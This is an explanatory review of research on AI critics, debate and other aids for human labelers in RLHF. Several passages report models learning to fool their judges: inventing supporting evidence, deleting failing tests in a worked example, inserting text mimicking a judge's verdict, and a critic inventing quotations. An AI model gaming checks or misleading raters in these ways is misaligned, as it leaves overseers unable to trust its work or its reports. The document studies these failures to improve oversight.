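In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The researchers trained one version with a reward model built from judgements of this task, and another with a general reward model built from chatbot users' votes. In the second task, a model wrote programs. The researchers had found that people typically checked a program with two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two easiest tests for the problem.

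The researchers then hired 35 freelancers to judge the answers to the questions and 10 students to judge the programs. The raters had three minutes per answer or ten per program, and could run the programs. They earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether an output came from before or after the training.

| | Answers, task-specific reward | Answers, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
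| Rise in raters' approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Raters' judgements that were wrong, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that raters approved, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | up 18.3 points |

The share of correct outputs barely rose. With the task-specific reward, raters were wrong on 58.5% of two-choice questions, which is worse than chance. The models had learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence, and to write programs that were harder to read but still passed the raters' own tests.

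The models were small and the raters worked fast, so these numbers don't predict what would happen with critiques. The programming task is the closer parallel because its reward missed the same kinds of flaws in every program, as a single critic might, and the model learned to write programs with those flaws.

### When labelers see only part of what happened

A mathematical result explains why this can happen even with careful labelers. Suppose a labeler sees only an observation $o$, such as a test report, and not everything the model did, $s$. A reasonable labeler considers what could have produced the observation and averages over the possibilities:

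$$\text{value}(o) = \sum_s \text{belief}(s \mid o) \times \text{value}(s)$$

Ordinary RLHF treats the resulting label as a judgement of $s$ itself. With unlimited data, the reward model therefore learns how good $s$ looks to the labeler, and training maximizes that.

In another made-up example, two versions of a coding model try to fix a bug, and labelers see only whether the tests pass. Version A fixes the bug 70% of the time and otherwise leaves a failing test. Version B fixes it 50% of the time but always deletes the failing tests, so labelers never see a failure. If labelers believe that passing tests mean a 90% chance of a real fix, A's average reward is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 and B's is 0.9. Training would favour B, although A fixes the bug more often.

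In general, if the behaviour that looks best to labelers differs from the best behaviour, a model that maximizes how good its work looks to them must make them overrate that work more, or underrate it less, than the best model would. Increasing overrating is a form of deception, even if the model has no intent to deceive. Reducing underrating can be harmless, but it can also mean that the model puts effort into showing its good work instead of doing more of it.

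This result doesn't include a critic. A true critique would reduce the problem by showing labelers more of what happened, for example that the tests are missing, while a false one would mislead them. The result also assumes that labelers know their view is limited and reason well about it, which isn't true of someone who treats a critique as a complete list of flaws.

### Beliefs and inconsistent labelers

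Labelers' beliefs about a model can affect their labels too. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare pairs of videos of a self-driving car, one showing a faster drive and the other a more cautious one. Beforehand, one group had watched the car drive well and another had watched it crash. The group that saw the crash preferred the cautious drives more often. The effect was small, the analysis used only 138 of 259 participants, and neither group differed measurably from people who had seen no video.

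The researchers also proved a limit on the harm that a wrong belief can do in a simplified setting where labels contain no random errors. If a labeler's estimate of an action's value is off by $\delta$, the trained model loses at most

$$\frac{\delta}{1 - \gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ measures how much later rewards count compared with immediate ones. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an error of 1 point can cost up to 10. This is a worst case, and in the researchers' simulation the correct belief didn't always produce the best model. A critique that lists serious flaws might lower labelers' opinion of a model in the same way as the crash video, but the study tested no critiques.

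Labelers who seem merely inconsistent may still err in the same direction. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) analysed people's ratings, from 0 to 100, of how harmful requests to an AI were. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to an equivalent request worded differently. Such inconsistency would average out if it were random, but the more inconsistent half of the raters scored requests about 13 points less harmful on average than the other half. Removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests.

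Those raters had no AI help, so the 18.6% figure doesn't measure the effect of critiques. The changed verdicts may not be better, since there are no correct ratings to check them against. Ghafouri and colleagues also do not establish whether removing the raters would improve a reward model. The result still shows that a majority vote can preserve a bias that looks like noise.

### Critics may remove more bias than they add

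These findings also weaken the case against critics, because labelers tend to make the same mistakes even without a critic. Kohli estimates that ten people's votes on the sentence questions carry only as much information as four to six independent votes. People share habits such as approving answers that are long or sound confident, and a reward model can learn those habits as it can learn a critic's mistakes.

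Labelers also tend to miss the same subtle flaws. If all flaws were equally hard to find, the detection rates in the summary experiment imply that a majority of five labelers would notice a planted flaw 13% of the time without critiques and 41% of the time with them. Training without critiques would therefore consistently reward many flawed answers. Critiques could reduce that bias even if they added some false complaints.

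McAleese and colleagues' check of "flawless" answers fits this view, although nobody confirmed that the extra problems labelers found were real. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that people curating preference data reached agreement rates of 87% to 93% with AI tools and 81% without them. It also reports that reward models improved when trained on carefully verified data. The AI tools weren't critiques, however, and shared mistakes would also raise agreement.

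Whether a critic helps or harms the trained model overall probably depends on the critic and on how hard the company trains against the labels. A critic that halves the number of labelers' mistakes but makes the rest predictable could improve a model early in training and harm it later, once the model has found answers that exploit those remaining mistakes.

### The missing training comparison

The direct test is to collect one set of labels with critiques and one without, train a model on each, and compare the models. McAleese and colleagues call this ideal but say they didn't do it because of the cost. They assumed instead that labelers who catch more bugs produce data that trains a better model, but they note that this might be false because critics may add new consistent biases while removing old ones.

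No later study appears to have made this comparison with human labelers. OpenAI published no results for models trained on labels its critic models helped produce. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) says there is no documented case of a leading lab using methods for supervising highly capable models, such as debate between AIs, in production.

The closest experiment replaced the labelers with an AI. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model acting as judge and assigning the rewards. In one version the judge saw only the solution, and in the other it also saw a critique arguing that the solution was wrong. The trained model learned to write both solutions and critiques, and it received a higher reward for a critique when the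 judge rejected the solution. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress.

Without the critic, the model soon learned to fool the judge, for example by inserting text made to look like the judge's own verdict. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. Each reward averaged eight votes by the same judge, which smoothed out random variation but not mistakes the judge made every time. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and stayed near its peak. Training directly on the right answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap.

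The critic also learned to mislead. In early runs it won almost every time by writing long critiques, so the researchers capped them at 150 words. When they weakened the judge by removing its step-by-step reasoning, the critic invented quotations and used capital letters for emphasis, and the judge often believed it. Even so, the model trained with this critic was more accurate than the one trained without a critic, and letting the model reply to the critique improved accuracy further. This is the best evidence that a critic can do more good than harm in training despite its false claims, but people may react to bluffing differently than this judge did, and most tasks that labelers judge have no single correct answer.

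In the same study, preliminary runs with a critic that didn't learn alongside the model did no better than runs without a critic. This matters for labeling because a critic such as CriticGPT stays the same until the company replaces it, while the model keeps changing. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that critiques reliably helped an AI judge only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

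## Tests of ways to reduce over-reliance

If a vote among labelers can't remove the mistakes a critic causes, a company has to keep labelers from accepting false comments. Researchers have tested several ways to do this, but mostly on people choosing food, solving mazes or answering quiz questions. Of the remedies described here, only critiques of critiques were tested on people judging AI-written critiques.

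These remedies can also make people ignore good advice, so the results need to cover right advice as well as wrong.

### Thinking before seeing the advice

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 crowd workers photos of meals. The workers had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with one that was similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements with a short explanation, and it identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

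In some rounds workers saw the advice at once. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think: deciding first and then revising, waiting 30 seconds for the advice, or having to click a button to see it. These are the results for picking the ingredient to replace:

| | No AI | Advice at once | Made to think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | not applicable | 64% | 48% |
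| Right, on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The thinking designs cut the harm from wrong advice roughly in half, from 41 points below unaided workers to 22. Yet overall accuracy barely changed. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so the averages imply these accuracy rates on the other three quarters:

$$\frac{56 - 0.25 \times 8}{0.75} = 72\% \text{ (advice at once)}, \quad \frac{57 - 0.25 \times 27}{0.75} = 67\% \text{ (made to think)}$$

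Workers who had to think also made less use of correct advice, as Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) also point out in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. By a rough estimate, the designs gain 19 points when the AI is wrong and lose 5 when it is right, so they raise overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time. With a more reliable critic, they could lower it.

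The benefit was also smaller when the researchers counted the whole decision, including the replacement. On that stricter measure, workers followed wrong advice 26% of the time instead of 30%, a difference that could be due to chance, and the designs helped mainly people who said they enjoy mental effort. Workers found the thinking designs more complex. The three designs performed about equally well, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first is best.

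Having people decide before they see an AI's answer doesn't by itself prevent over-reliance. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had 192 people record a guess before they consulted an AI about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The probability they gave to the AI's answer still rose from 53% to 81% on average, and it also rose when the AI was wrong. Every participant guessed first, so the study can't show how much worse they would have done without guessing.

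The main drawback of having labelers review an answer before seeing the critic's comments, as Tufano and colleagues recommend for code, would be the extra time. Labelers would spend as long as they do without a critic, and then have to check the comments too.

### Making claims quicker to check

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people skip checking an AI's answer when checking takes about as much effort as doing the task themselves. They tested this on 731 people in five studies, using mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze, and when the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

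Highlighting the path made no measurable difference on small and medium mazes. On the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, people who saw the highlighted path followed fewer wrong suggestions. Describing the path in words ("left, up, right") worked no better than giving a suggestion with no explanation, presumably because following the words was as tedious as solving the maze. In another version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, though only 15 people tried it. Paying 50 cents per correct maze instead of one cent also reduced over-reliance, but DeepMind's bonus for fact-checkers did not prevent it.

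On the largest mazes, the highlighted path also raised overall accuracy. Rejecting advice indiscriminately would have lowered it, since the AI was right four times out of five. Quick checks therefore seem to help people tell good advice from bad, and the thinking designs helped much less with this.

But the simulated AI's explanations always exposed its errors, while a critic's explanations usually don't. Nothing in CriticGPT's false comment about a package name exposed the error the way a path through a wall did. The closest equivalent to such an explanation is a code critique that gives an input on which the program fails. Quotes help less. They saved labelers only a little time in the summary experiment, though DeepMind's fact-checkers avoided over-reliance when they saw quotations without a verdict.

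Recchia and colleagues tried to make checking easier by telling people what to look up. They paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions each, with about 20 minutes of web research per question. Everyone saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and half also saw a list of questions that GPT-4 suggested researching. For a question about how to translate "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" into Lojban, the first item on the list was about the exact meanings of the two candidate verbs.

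The list didn't help. Freelancers who had it were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those who didn't. Those with the list moved toward GPT-4's wrong answers as much as the others, but less toward its right ones. This may be partly because the suggested questions were weak, as experts judged only about 40% of them likely to help a non-expert. In both groups, research made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, even wrong ones, perhaps because they counted support for part of an answer as support for the whole answer. Ten people who had only web search were right 73% of the time.

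### Adding an AI that argues back

In a debate, two AI models or people argue for opposite answers, and a judge who knows less than they do decides between them. Each debater can point out the other's false claims. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, ran 413 sessions of debate or one-sided advice. The judges answered two-choice questions about science fiction stories they had not read. The debaters and advisers had read the stories and could show the judges verified quotes. Half of the advisers had to argue for the wrong answer.

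When humans argued, judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after one-sided advice. Debates were about a third shorter. Human advisers arguing for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. In about half of all mistakes after one-sided advice, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest adviser. In 46% of the mistakes after debates, the honest debater had left out important evidence, and in 33% the judge had ended the debate before anyone could answer the last argument.

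Debate had no advantage over one-sided advice when GPT-4 did the arguing (78% compared with 80%). GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers, so judges caught it 87% of the time. Stronger models may not share this weakness. According to Recchia and colleagues, Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that judges agreed more with stronger AI advisers and became less accurate as a result.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, repeated the comparison with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and 507 people. Participants chose between two statements about a little-known scientific or technical subject, such as supersonic aircraft, then read either a debate or one-sided advice and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate but did not change measurably with one-sided advice (51.3% to 48.8%).

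The gain from debate may not reflect better judgment. The debate group started below the 50% that guessing would give, so people who merely became unsure and guessed would have gained almost nine points. The percentages also imply groups of only 92 and 80 people, and the nine-point gap between their final scores could be due to chance. Combining judges added little. In a larger pool of people who had read debates, individuals were right 61.3% of the time and majority votes 62.5%. Discussing the debate in a group left accuracy about the same.

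*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also reports that debate did better than one-sided advice, with human judges right 70.1% of the time after debates.

All these comparisons make one-sided advice look worse than a typical critic's would, because the adviser has to defend a wrong answer about half the time. A labeler's critic flags apparent errors and may be right far more often. Recchia and colleagues tested this more realistic case in the study where people guessed first. The AI's own answer was right on three-quarters of the questions, and all participants could question the AI. Half of them also read its arguments for both possible answers beforehand.

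Participants who read both arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the other participants and 75% for the AI alone. The four-point gain over the other participants could be due to chance. Those who read both arguments followed the AI less and were right more often on the questions it got wrong. The researchers found no matching loss of accuracy on the questions the AI got right, but these participants' stated confidence matched their accuracy less well.

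Other studies did find such a loss. One was Si and colleagues' test of two-sided explanations. Another, according to Recchia and colleagues, was a 2024 study by Kenton and others in which weaker AI models did the judging. So debate can reduce over-reliance partly by making people doubt good advice.

The experiments with human judges didn't test the task of a labeler reading a critique, who has to decide which comments are true when several, or none, may be. Debate judges also weigh criticism, but they do it to choose between two answers that someone is defending.

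Questioning a single AI may also help less than Bowman and colleagues' experiment suggested. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and found that, on exam questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were right less often. Some of the teams' success may have come from answering what they knew and trusting the model on the rest. Once models know more than people on every subject, that strategy will do no better than trusting the model on everything.

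### Critiques of critiques

Wen and colleagues argued that judging a criticism of a proof is easier than reviewing the proof, and they also tested whether judging a criticism of the criticism is even easier. Their 32 labelers, all graduates, worked on sets of 64 multiple-choice exam questions.

In the first experiment, people wrote all the answers and critiques. One group of labelers answered the questions. A second group read two of those answers, critiqued them and gave their own answer. A third group read the two answers and two critiques, then did the same. Accuracy rose at each step on all five exams, going from 66.3% to 82.5% to 90.6% in mathematics. But the second step added only 2.8 points in English reading and 1.6 points (one question in 64) on a civil service exam.

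The second step also uses more labor, since somebody has to write the earlier answers and critiques. Wen and colleagues therefore compared critiques of critiques with a majority vote among critiques that took about the same total effort. They beat the vote by four points in mathematics and by less than a point in English reading, and tied with it in Chinese reading.

In the second experiment, Qwen models with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters wrote the answers and critiques, and people judged the last step. The exams were harder, so that the models did better than the labelers did alone. The table gives the share of questions that people got right:

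| What people read | Maths, small model | Maths, large model | English, small model | English, large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 43.8% | 43.8% | 34.4% | 34.4% |
| AI answers | 53.1% | 68.8% | 59.4% | 67.2% |
| AI answers and critiques | 56.3% | 70.3% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| All of these and critiques of the critiques | 54.7% | 65.6% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

Most of the gain in accuracy came from seeing the AI's answers. Adding critiques raised people's scores by one to five questions out of 64 in three cases and lowered them by two in the fourth. Adding critiques of those critiques lowered accuracy in three of the four cases and raised it in one. Differences of a few questions could easily be chance. In 10 of 12 comparisons, people scored higher than the AI had at the step they were judging, so they were not just copying it. Time per question stayed the same or fell in most cases.

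People judged AI-written critiques in this experiment, but Wen and colleagues did not separate the results by whether the critiques were right. The experiment therefore can't show whether an extra layer made people accept fewer false claims or reject more true ones.

### Planting items with known answers

A company can mix items with known answers, often called golden questions, into a labeler's work to check their accuracy. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 90 people who chose the safer of two AI responses. Each person judged nine pairs, two of which were golden questions, and could earn a bonus worth half the base pay by answering both correctly.

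For half of the people, the golden questions looked like the other questions. Those who got both right were correct on 92.2% of the other pairs, compared with 81.1% for those who missed at least one. For the other half, the golden questions contained an instruction such as "please select Response 2". These separated careful from careless people less well (90.3% compared with 83.3%), probably because the questions were easy to recognize.

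Two questions are a weak test, since someone who guesses will pass a quarter of the time. With ten questions that falls to about one in a thousand, and Liu and colleagues recommend a few tens or up to a hundred. Their mathematical model also shows why adding questions helps less than one might expect. A labeler whose chance of failing by bad luck has become small can afford to make less effort, and will ease off toward the pass mark. If the company adjusts the test to keep effort at the desired level, the variance of the pass-or-fail result shrinks only in proportion to

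$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n \log n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of golden questions. If effort stayed fixed, it would shrink exponentially.

The people in this experiment had no AI help. The results show that the method identifies careless labelers, but because every group had golden questions, they don't show that it makes labelers more careful. The method could also miss over-reliance. If a critic is right on 90% of items, a labeler who copies it without reading will pass a two-question test 81% of the time. To catch that labeler, the company would need to plant items where the critique is known to be false, much as Riley and colleagues planted false marks in translations. It would also need items with true critiques, or labelers could pass by rejecting everything.

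Liu and colleagues choose golden questions by picking the pairs that a reward model is most certain about. This ensures clear answers but favours easy items. Convincing false critiques mislead labelers most on hard items, so a labeler who accepts false claims about an unfamiliar library could still do well on such a test.
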